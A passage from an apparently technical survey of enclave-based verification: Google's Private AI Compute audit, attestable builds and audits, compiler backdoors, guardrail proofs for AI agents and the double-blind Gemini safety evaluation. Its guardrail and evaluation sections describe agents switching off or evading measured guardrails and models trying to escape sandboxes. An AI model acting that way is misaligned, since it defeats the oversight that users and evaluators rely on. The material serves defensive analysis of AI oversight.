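The consultants also noticed that a function in the library, meant to check whether an attestation belongs to the current connection, reported success even if no attestation had succeeded. They didn't count this as a vulnerability because it shouldn't happen in normal use, though a bug elsewhere could make it matter. Anyone can look for such mistakes in Oak Session because Google publishes the library's code, but outsiders can't do the same for Borg Prime or the TPU software.

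### What lay outside the review

Several parts of the system that users depend on were outside the scope of the review or received only limited attention.

- Google excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps.
- The consultants checked that Google used ALTS, its internal encryption protocol, correctly, but did not review the code of ALTS itself.
- The architecture review covered the TPU platform, but none of the detailed reviews covered the TPU hardware.
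- The consultants read the rules for administrator access but didn't test whether Google's systems enforce them.
- They gave the more than 370 internal services that the software may contact only a "light-touch" review.

NCC Group's consultants also depended on Google for some of the evidence. To show that crashes don't expose prompts, Google crashed three programs while sharing its screen with the consultants, and no memory dump appeared. Google states in its documentation that only these three programs handle unencrypted user data, but the consultants couldn't confirm this. Their dependence on Google goes beyond the usual limits of a private audit, because they were using Google's own tools to check Google's claims.

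The transparency log wasn't ready for independent use either. The instructions for auditors didn't explain how to recognise Google's genuine signing keys, so someone following them could have accepted a release signed with any key. It was also unclear whether the log covered every configuration file that could affect security. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and people it admitted could verify the software.

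### The case for relying on one company

Google can argue that this arrangement is practical. It already runs infrastructure that serves its models at millions of queries per second, and it has built security procedures around that infrastructure. Adapting it was probably quicker than building a separate system that outsiders could inspect. Google also has commercial reasons to keep its TPU designs, server software and model weights secret, and a private review lets specialists see some of this without revealing it to competitors.

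Google is also clearly responsible if prompts leak. It can't blame another company's chip or cloud service, and it would suffer for breaking such a public promise. This gives Google a strong reason to be careful, but it deters deliberate misuse only if someone is likely to discover it.

Anderson and colleagues offer a more technical defence. Some machine has to process the unencrypted prompt, and whoever designs that machine could make it copy the prompt. In principle, cryptographers can avoid this by computing on encrypted data or by splitting the work among several companies so that no single company sees the prompt. Both methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. The consultants conclude that Google unavoidably has the power to see the data, and say they know of no commercially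 reasonable protection it has left out.

This argument is convincing for the TPUs but weaker for the software. Google's control of the chip design doesn't explain why Borg Prime has to be the only system that checks measurements. Like Apple, Google could let phones check measurements against a public log and release the binaries for inspection. Secretly changing the software would then be much riskier for Google, though it could still hide a change in the hardware. Companies can also share responsibility for the hardware, as under Apple's two-vendor rule on Google Cloud.

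### What Google has delivered since the launch

At launch, Google called the external review a "foundational step" and promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers, to commission more audits and to make more of the code and binaries available for inspection. It also promised to pay researchers for finding flaws in the service.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that Google has since published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. If the phone itself checks the software against the public record, Google could no longer authorise an unlisted release through Borg Prime alone.

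Help Net Security doesn't say in its article whether researchers can download the binaries, so it is unclear how much outsiders can learn from the record. The publication also doesn't name the auditor.

The same month, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that the service, which had until then discarded everything at the end of a task, would keep information between sessions. Google plans to store each user's information in an encrypted database and leave the keys on the user's devices. When the model needs the information, an enclave will decrypt it, process the request, save anything new and encrypt it again.

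This should protect the database from someone who copies the disk, but it doesn't protect against the enclave's own software, which has to read the information to use it. Under the original design, a harmful software release could copy only what a phone sent with each request. Once the service has a memory, such a release could also copy whatever the user's device unlocks from earlier sessions.

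## Attested builds and audits: proving properties of code that stays secret

NCC Group's consultants read parts of Google's server code, but users can't repeat that work. Enclaves could do some of it. In an attestable build, a compiler runs inside a TEE and the chip signs a record of which source code produced which binary. In an attestable code audit, a program that looks for flaws runs inside a TEE and the chip signs its result. With both records, a company could prove properties of its server software while keeping the code secret.

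### Compiling inside an enclave

An attacker who controls a build server can alter software without touching its source code. In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and added a backdoor to the company's updates. The source code repository was unchanged, and investigators found the cause only by examining the build machines. Hugenroth and colleagues discuss this case in *Attestable builds* and propose the following procedure.

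1. A change to the source code triggers a build, and the build service starts a new enclave from a public image.
2. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted programs.
3. Software in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, calculates their digest and passes it to the Enclave Client.
4. The Enclave Client stores this digest and refuses any later replacement.
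5. The sandbox runs the build and reports the digest of the finished binary.
6. The Enclave Client has the hardware sign a certificate with three values: the measurement of the enclave's image, the source digest and the binary digest.
7. The build service publishes the certificate in a transparency log and destroys the enclave.

Someone who downloads the binary can hash it, check the certificate and look it up in the log. Nobody has to repeat the compilation, so the stray timestamps and directory names that prevent reproducible builds don't matter.

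The sandbox is necessary because compiling a project runs the project's own scripts. The chip protects the enclave from the host but doesn't separate programs inside the enclave from each other, so without the sandbox a malicious script could replace the source digest. The Enclave Client therefore accepts that digest before any of the project's code runs. It can accept the binary's digest from the untrusted sandbox because users will check it against the file they received.

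The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, and used it to compile 11 projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages from the Linux distribution Debian that still lacked reproducible builds. None needed source code changes. Starting an enclave took about 42 seconds. Building all 11 projects then took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes it took in a sandbox on an ordinary server. With a stricter sandbox, the increase was 62%. The text editor Neovim compiled 10% faster in the enclave, probably because the enclave keeps all its files in memory.

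Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They considered four attacks: altering the source code, altering the build's output, altering the enclave image, and substituting a fake repository. In each case, Tamarin found an attack when the researchers left out the relevant check, and proved that none existed in the model when they included it. The proofs assume that the hardware and the log are trustworthy. They cover only the protocol's design, so the prototype's code could still contain mistakes.

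Users who distrust a chip maker can get extra protection if the build is also reproducible. Three build services could compile the same source on hardware from three manufacturers. If the binaries are identical, a user only has to trust that at least one of the manufacturers is honest, without knowing which.

### Sending secret source code to a builder

Hugenroth and colleagues designed their system to protect the build from tampering and treated source code secrecy as an optional addition. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a build tool from their company, Confidential.ai, that can keep the source code secret. The developer first requests an attestation report from the build enclave. If the measurement in the report matches a known release of Kettle, the developer sends the source code through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the cloud host never sees it.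 Developers can compute the expected measurement themselves because Kettle's image is open source and reproducible.

Kettle also arranges the digests of all build inputs in a Merkle tree. A company can use the tree to prove that it compiled its program with, say, the patched version of a library, without listing its other components.

Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one but don't consider further hardening necessary for the cryptographic chain to hold. This is reasonable for a developer who only distrusts the cloud host, but less reassuring for a user who distrusts the developer, because the developer's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that records the result.

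### Two certificates

Imamura combines an attestable build with an attestable code audit. Let *S* be the secret source code, *C* the secret build settings and H a hash function. The builder compiles *S* and issues a certificate that links the source to the measurement *m*<sub>*B*</sub> of the finished binary:

Build certificate: (H(*S*), H(*C*)) → *m*<sub>*B*</sub>

The auditor examines the same source and issues a certificate that links it to a verdict *V*:

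Audit certificate: (H(*S*), H(*C*), *K*) → *V*

Here *K* is the audit's public configuration. It specifies the tools and their settings, such as the rules for a code scanner or the instructions for a language model that reviews the code. The chip signs each certificate together with the measurement of the program that issued it.

Users see the digests, *K* and *V*, but not the source code, the build settings or the binary. A digest hides a short settings file less reliably than a long program, because someone could hash likely versions of the file until one matched.

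### Following the chain to a running service

The hypothetical chat company from earlier promises not to store conversations. Suppose the digests of its source code and build settings are 5d09 and 88b2. The company runs a public builder and gets the certificate (5d09, 88b2) → a41f. It then runs a public auditor containing a tool that traces where messages can go inside a program. The resulting certificate is (5d09, 88b2, *K*) → "no path from messages to disk".

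The company sends both certificates to the user's app, which makes the following checks.

1. The app carries out the usual attestation exchange with the server and obtains the measurement a41f.
2. It checks the chip's signature on the build certificate and compares the builder's measurement with the one that outsiders have calculated from the builder's public code.
3. It checks the audit certificate in the same way.
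4. It confirms that both certificates contain 5d09 and 88b2, and that the build certificate leads to a41f.
5. It decides whether *K* and the verdict meet the user's requirements.

If all the checks succeed, the server is running a binary compiled from source code in which the tool found no path from messages to disk. The app now has evidence about the program behind a41f, whereas in the ordinary exchange it had to accept that number because the company had announced it.

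Suppose the company decides to store conversations after all. It adds a few lines to the source, which changes the source digest to 3e6a and the binary's measurement to 7c02. The table shows how the app would detect several attempts to hide this. In the last attempt, the company leaves the source unchanged and uses a build setting to switch on storage code that was there from the beginning.

| What the company tries | Why the chain breaks |
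|---|---|
| Running the new binary with the old certificates | The server's measurement is 7c02, but the build certificate leads to a41f |
| Getting a new build certificate and reusing the old audit | The build certificate contains 3e6a and the audit certificate contains 5d09 |
| Auditing the new source | The tool finds a path from messages to disk |
| Altering the auditor so that it approves everything | The auditor's measurement differs from the public one |
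| Changing a build setting after the audit | The two certificates contain different settings digests |

The company can reuse both certificates for every server and every customer. The certificates don't need a nonce, because the live exchange with the server already contains one. But if the chip manufacturer withdraws approval of the firmware that the builder ran on, the company has to recompile the program. Without a reproducible build, the new binary will probably have a different measurement, and the company will have to replace the software on all its servers.

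### What Imamura implemented

The prototype covers a small part of this design. It is an SGX enclave that receives a Python script, checks its syntax and runs Bandit, a free scanner that looks for common security mistakes in Python code. The enclave then produces a signed report containing a digest computed from the results and the script's digest. Imamura did not implement the builder, a service running the audited code or the software that would follow the chain.

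The experiment shows that an existing scanner can run in an enclave without modification. Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype provides much stronger evidence that building in an enclave is practical, but neither project connected the build to the audit. Running Bandit on a script is also far easier than the audit in the example. Bandit looks for patterns such as hard-coded passwords and isn't designed to detect that a server writes customers' messages to a file.

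The design also applies to AI models. Imamura describes a company that publishes its inference server but keeps the model's weights secret. The auditor would test the model in an enclave with a graphics processor, for example on how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The auditor would then issue a certificate linking the digest of the weights to the score. Weights are not compiled, so no builder is needed. The public server includes the same digest in its attestation evidence, so a user could confirm that the model answering a question is the one the auditor scored.

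### What a verdict is worth

The chain requires trust in the builder and the auditor instead of the company. Imamura therefore requires both to be open to inspection, through either reproducible source code or public binaries. If the chat company supplied a secret auditor, its certificate would be as uninformative as a bare digest. The public source code or binaries can belong to a general tool that many companies share, while each company keeps its own program secret.

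How much a verdict proves depends on the tool that produced it. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, so a clean result means only that no failure occurred during that test. A formal proof is stronger, but it covers only the specified property and holds only under its assumptions. The company also has the auditor's code, so it can rewrite its own program until the tool stops flagging it, without removing the behaviour that was flagged.

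Imamura acknowledges that a developer could also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. The problem is worse with language models, because their reviews vary from one run to the next. If a model misses a certain backdoor 10% of the time and the runs are independent, a developer who repeats the audit 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean verdict (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). Imamura recommends that users specify in advance which audits they require. To prevent repeated attempts, the auditor would also have to record every run in a public log.

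Build scripts can also be used to get around the audit. Hugenroth and colleagues allow builds to use the internet, provided that developers fix the digests of the components they download. A malicious script could break this rule and download a finished program from elsewhere. The build certificate would still be correct because the source digest covers the script. Anyone could read the script in an open project, but only the auditor can do so when the source is secret. The auditor must therefore examine the scripts and every component they fetch, or the builder must block downloads that don't match a fixed digest.

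Even a good source audit could have missed some of the flaws in WhatsApp's Private Processing, such as the unmeasured ACPI tables, because an automated review of application code doesn't test the software under a hostile hypervisor. Enclave audits are better suited to routine checks that have to be repeated for each release, such as Meta's weekly updates, than to replacing specialists.

It also matters who owns the machine that runs the builder and auditor, because a developer who extracted its attestation key could sign any certificate. Imamura recommends machines owned by a neutral party, such as a large cloud provider.

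### Compromised compilers

A compromised compiler would defeat the whole chain. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how such a compiler could escape any inspection of source code.

Thompson first altered a C compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password that worked for every account. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new binary. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source. From then on, the compromised binary would turn the clean source into another compromised compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

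When building the chat company's server, a compiler like this could add code that stores messages. The source would be clean, so the auditor would find nothing, and the app would accept both certificates. The builder's measurement covers its compiler, so if somebody discovers the fault later, the transparency log will show which binaries are affected. That won't protect messages users have already sent.

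Wheeler describes a test for such compilers and credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who published it in 1998. Let *A* be the binary of the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and *T* a second compiler from a different origin. Let c(*s*, *X*) be the result of compiling *s* with compiler *X*.

1. Compile the source with the second compiler: *A*<sub>1</sub> = c(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile the source again with the result: *A*<sub>2</sub> = c(*s*, *A*<sub>1</sub>).
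3. Compare *A*<sub>2</sub> with *A*, bit for bit.

*A*<sub>1</sub> will usually differ from *A* in its bytes, because the two compilers generate different machine code. But if *T* translated the source correctly, *A*<sub>1</sub> behaves as the source specifies, so when it compiles *s*, its output *A*<sub>2</sub> should be the same binary that an untampered *A* would produce. If *A*<sub>2</sub> and *A* are identical, the source code accurately represents the suspect binary. *T* can be slow, and can even contain a backdoor that doesn't affect the test. Wheeler recommends first checking that *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*, since a compiler that doesn't could fail the test even if nobody has tampered with it.

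Hugenroth and colleagues object that Wheeler's method leaves open where to get a trusted second compiler and a trustworthy machine to run it on. Volunteers in the Bootstrappable Builds project are working on the first problem by building modern systems from very small precompiled programs. Wheeler's method also requires the source code of the compiler being tested. This isn't a serious obstacle for attestable builds, because the builder has to be open to inspection anyway. A single test of its compiler could serve every company that uses the builder, and none of them would have to reveal their own programs.

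The test covers only the compiler. Thompson warned that an attacker could plant the same kind of fault in other programs that handle code, or in the processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

### Earlier ways to certify properties

Imamura describes two later protocols that developed Sadeghi and Stüble's idea of having a trusted third party certify a computer's properties. In one, from 2006, the third party inspects a configuration and issues a credential, which the computer can use to prove that it has the property without revealing its configuration. The other, from 2008, needs no third party during the exchange. The participants agree on a list of acceptable configurations, and the computer proves that its own is on the list without revealing which one.

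Both protocols hide which software a particular computer runs, but somebody must still inspect every configuration on the list, and outsiders can't do that when the code is secret. The credential in the 2006 protocol proves only that the third party signed it, not that anyone inspected the software. An enclave audit improves on this because its certificate is evidence that a particular tool processed that exact source code.

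In proof-carrying code, which dates from the 1990s, the developer attaches a mathematical proof to a binary, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the program. The user doesn't have to trust any inspector but does need the binary. The method works only for properties that the proof system can express, such as safe use of memory. Imamura suggests giving such proofs to the auditor as a secret input. The enclave would check the proof, and the user would see only the verdict.

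### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a secret program compiles to a certain binary or passes a certain audit. Users would not need to trust a chip manufacturer, because the proof relies on mathematics and on software that anyone can inspect.

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), Ron and Monperrus tested this approach on compilation. They ran a small C compiler inside RISC Zero, a virtual machine that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. They compiled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two cryptography libraries, OpenSSL and libsodium. With the library files, they also tried changing the compiler, the source or the output, or reusing an old proof, and verification detected every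 attempt.

Half of the random programs were smaller than 2.4 kilobytes, yet the median time to compile one and generate the proof was 79 seconds, about 8,600 times as long as ordinary compilation, which took 0.009 seconds. At the same ratio, compiling Clang with a proof would take about 320 days, based on the 54 minutes that Hugenroth and colleagues needed to build it on an ordinary server. The build took 63 minutes in their enclave. The comparison is crude because the compilers and machines differ, but it supports Imamura's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for this purpose.

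Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, during which a user with the source code could have recompiled the file thousands of times. For files this small, the proof is useful only to people who can't recompile because the source is secret. Ron and Monperrus assumed that everyone has the source code and used the proofs only as evidence that the compilation was correct, so they didn't test the case where the source is secret.

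### An open safety filter around a secret agent

A developer can also publish only the part of the system that enforces a promise. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Developers often say their agent has a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, but users can't tell whether the filter is running when the agent is on someone else's server.

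Jin and colleagues put an open-source guardrail in an enclave, together with an open-source wrapper that all the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through. The chip measures both. The developer then loads the secret agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the enclave produces a report containing the measurement and H(*x*, *r*), a digest of the user's request *x* and the answer *r*. The user compares the measurement with that of the public code and recalculates the digest. If both match, the answer came through the guardrail.

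The researchers tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38% slower. Producing a report took another tenth of a second. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as a basic server that could run the same agent.

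A valid proof can accompany a harmful answer because guardrails miss some unsafe text. One of the guardrails tested was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose answers get past it. And the enclave sent the text to an outside service instead of running Llama Guard itself, so users had to trust that service to run the right model.

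The wrapper must also resist tampering by the agent it contains. An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might switch off the guardrail after the chip has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as a system prompt, and no executable code. This would make the proof more reliable, but developers could no longer keep any of the agent's program code secret.

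## The Gemini double-blind evaluation: testing a proprietary model in an enclave

When an outside organisation tests a language model for safety, both sides have secrets to protect, unlike in the schemes for certifying secret code, where only the developer does. The evaluator wants to keep its test prompts from the developer, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights and inference code from the evaluator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside organisations had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models inside an enclave that was meant to protect both sets of secrets. The participants published a method for approving code that the other side can't fully read, but admitted that they had not managed to follow it completely.

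### Why both sides have secrets

Evaluators usually test a proprietary model by sending prompts to the developer's servers through an API, so the developer receives every prompt in plain text. If the prompts end up in training data, the next model may do well on the test because it has seen the questions before, a problem called benchmark contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites research showing that contamination inflates scores, especially in larger models. A developer can promise not to log the prompts, but the evaluator can't check whether the promise is kept, and an employee could break it by accident.

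An evaluator with a copy of the weights could run the test on its own computers, but developers rarely allow this. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and stolen weights could also be misused or threaten national security. Tinfoil (2026), which proposed a similar arrangement called a "verifiable clean room", adds that even the size of the weights or serving code can be sensitive. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

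More developers will soon face this conflict. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits.

### Two earlier trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public substitutes for both secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the Institute's test. The enclave ran on a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

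The person who wrote the test code worked with mock versions of the model and the data, in the right format but with invented contents. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code. Agreeing on the code and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Loading the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it had no real secrets to protect. It also left the model's architecture visible, which a developer with a proprietary model would usually want to hide.

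Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, went further and designed an attestable benchmark run, a test whose score the hardware certifies.

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave first makes a quantised version and signs a certificate linking the digests of the two.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
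3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and signs a certificate linking the digests of the model and the test to a single overall score. The certificate goes into a transparency log.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users, the enclave that hosts it compares the digest of the loaded weights with the certificate and stops if they differ.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the prototype was very slow.

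| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Inference in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as on a processor without one, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine and couldn't use all of it. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices in their table give that ratio for a processor without an enclave and about 48 for one with it. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with graphics processors that support confidential computing.

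The two processor versions used 4-bit weights and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once), and they scored lower than the version on the graphics processor. This is a problem for the first step, because the small model's score may be a poor guide to how the large one behaves, even though a certificate can prove that the small model came from the large one.

### Approving code without reading it

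Trask and colleagues introduce their method with a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires can start an enclave with an open-source program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Both read the program, check the attestation and send their numbers. This works because the program contains no secrets. In a model evaluation, however, the developer contributes inference code and the evaluator may contribute grading code, and both can contain trade secrets.

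The method relies on large programs being built from small functions. Much of a language model's inference code multiplies and adds tables of numbers, using functions from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. These functions are public, but how the developer combines them is secret. The developer can therefore redact parts of its code, as long as the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this when the developer submits the code, and the evaluator receives an attestation of the result.

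Suppose an evaluator receives a program that reads a prompt, passes it and the weights to a redacted function, and encrypts the answer so that only the evaluator can read it. The evaluator can't see whether the redacted function has 40 layers or 80. But the checker has confirmed that it uses only matrix multiplication, addition and a few similar operations, each of which takes numbers from memory and returns numbers to memory. None of them can write a file or open a network connection, so no combination of them can either. The prompt can affect only the answer, which goes to the evaluator. If the developer had hidden a line that saved prompts to a file, the checker would have found a function that wasn't on the list of allowed operations.

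This is why the restriction can substitute for reading the code. The evaluator wants to know that the program doesn't send the prompts anywhere, and if none of the functions it can call do so, neither does the program. The same reasoning doesn't show that the program runs the right model. A redacted function made of permitted operations could run an unusually cautious version of the model, or refuse every request that mentions a weapon, and the checker would still accept it.

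The checker also has to do more than search the code for forbidden names, because Python programs can choose which function to call while they are running, or replace one function with another. The list of permitted functions must leave out library functions that save data to disk. Trask and colleagues don't explain how syft-restrict handles such cases. Even permitted functions can leak a little information through timing. If the redacted code does extra multiplications whenever a prompt mentions a certain subject, whoever runs the machine might notice the delay.

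Protecting the developer from the evaluator's secret code is harder, because the evaluator receives the results. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that use the network and functions that could leak the developer's intellectual property. The list alone is unlikely to be enough, because grading code could copy the weights into its output using almost any function that returns numbers, even addition or multiplication. The developer would also have to prevent the grading code from reading the weights or limit the size of the output, as Schnabl and colleagues do by releasing a single score.

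### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Two organisations tested the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded in January 2026, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

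AVERI's test ran on Google Cloud, in a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and a single H100. The machine used Confidential Space, a Google system for processing sensitive data from several parties. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange between Google and AVERI. Trask and colleagues describe the intended procedure as follows.

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
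2. Each party requests an attestation report from the enclave and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Each party uploads its code, with any redactions, and its secret files.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, along with the checker's result for the redacted parts, and approves it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen.

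In the pilot, Google's weights streamed into the enclave, and Google's own server software ran the model there. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. Because AVERI graded the answers outside the enclave, no chip certified the result. If AVERI had published a score, outsiders would have had to trust it, whereas a score from Schnabl and colleagues' system comes with a certificate.

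### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Trask and colleagues disclose three differences between their design and what they did.

| | Design | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | The evaluator reads it, and redacted parts call only permitted functions | Some of Google's proprietary functions remained, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or have it checked against the list |
| Guest system | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same measurement | The source is public, but each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it |
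| Attestation | Each party checks the hardware's report without relying on a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |

Google's proprietary functions remained because rewriting the model's code using only open-source layers would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. But the argument for the list holds only if the list covers every function. If one proprietary function calculated how the words in a prompt relate to each other and also wrote the prompt to a file, the prompt would end up on the disk even if every other function were on the list.

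Confidential Space might prevent such a file from leaving the machine, but AVERI could not fully verify it either. Google publishes the system's source code and reference values, and an outside party has validated the build process, but AVERI couldn't rebuild the system to confirm that the source code matches the reference values. Wilde and colleagues had run into the same problem with Secret Network's older enclave.

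The third difference is the most serious because AVERI's other checks depended on the attestation. In the design, the evaluator checks the chip manufacturer's certificates and doesn't have to trust the cloud provider. In the pilot, AVERI relied on Google to vouch for a Google machine, much as phones did with Private AI Compute at its launch. An independent verification service from Intel may have been available. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, which Google commissioned in 2025, describes Confidential Space as integrated with that service. Trask and colleagues don't say why they used Google's services instead.

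These differences matter more because Google had so many roles. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. It also wrote the guest system and part of the unread code, and it vouched for the attestation. Google could therefore have defeated the protection without help from Intel or NVIDIA, whose closed firmware AVERI also had to trust.

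### What AVERI could conclude

AVERI had good reason to think that its prompts wouldn't end up in Google's training data by accident. In an ordinary API test, the prompts pass through servers that may log them, and someone may later add the logs to a dataset. In the pilot, AVERI sent encrypted prompts to a temporary enclave and decrypted the answers itself. A curious Google employee acting alone would probably have found it difficult to read the prompts. For a benchmark whose value depends on secrecy, this is better protection than a promise not to keep logs.

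Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same claim. This describes the design accurately but is too strong for the pilot, because AVERI could not rule out that Google as a company had read the prompts on purpose. There is no sign that it did, and doing so would have risked a scandal for very little gain.

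Google had to take much less on trust. Its weights stayed in its own cloud, and AVERI wouldn't have seen them in an API test either. The enclave added protection for the prompts, and all three shortcomings weakened that protection.

AVERI also relied on Google to load the right model. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google uses for its customers. AVERI could report how the model in the enclave answered, but it had only Google's word that this was the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The fourth step in Schnabl and colleagues' design addresses this problem, but it would require Google to serve its customers from attested enclaves too.

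### How strong the evidence is

Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to the other organisations that took part. AVERI said in a public exchange on X, cited by MINT Research, that it had taken no compensation for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. The authors are open about the shortcomings, which makes their account more credible, but nobody independent of the project has confirmed it.

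The report describes a demonstration but no attempts to attack the system, such as extracting prompts from the enclave, getting a forbidden function past syft-restrict or passing off altered software as genuine. Trail of Bits found serious flaws in WhatsApp's Private Processing by trying attacks of this kind, so the pilot's smooth run is weak evidence of how well the system would withstand them.

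Trask and colleagues also state that the system runs with less than 5% overhead. They took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100 and did not measure it in the pilot. It may well be right for the graphics processor, but it doesn't include the time people spent on the project. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck but don't say how long either took.

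It is also unclear how well the method will work for larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google has described as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, fit on one graphics processor. The largest models need many, with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 trial team warned that the timing of messages between graphics processors could reveal details of a model, and called for research on this before anyone relies on larger clusters.

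Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could one day help test models with advanced hacking skills. If a model tried to change its own weights or escape its sandbox, they write, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. Attestation doesn't normally work this way, because a launch measurement doesn't reflect later changes in memory. Even if the hash didn't match, other software would have to stop the machine. Their report gives a counterexample, in which an administrator logs in to an enclave and changes its code after the chip has signed the hash.

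## Closed chips and firmware: relying on the manufacturer's signature

A customer can check all the software that Tinfoil put into the enclave by rebuilding the enclave image and comparing its measurement with the published one, but this doesn't check the software that calculates and signs the measurement. The chip manufacturers write that software and keep most of it secret, so even a service that publishes all its own code depends on code that outsiders can't read.

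The lowest layer is microcode, which controls how a processor carries out the instructions in ordinary programs. AMD's chips also contain a small security processor whose firmware manages the memory encryption keys and signs attestation reports, and NVIDIA's graphics processors run their own firmware. Trask and colleagues describe the microcode and security-processor firmware as closed-source software that nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild. In *CVE-2024-56161*, a notice about a flaw in AMD's processors, Red Hat says it has "very limited to no visibility" into manufacturers' binary files, which in most cases it simply passes on to its customers. Intel's TDX module is open source, but it runs on a processor with closed microcode.

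### How NVIDIA vouches for its graphics processors

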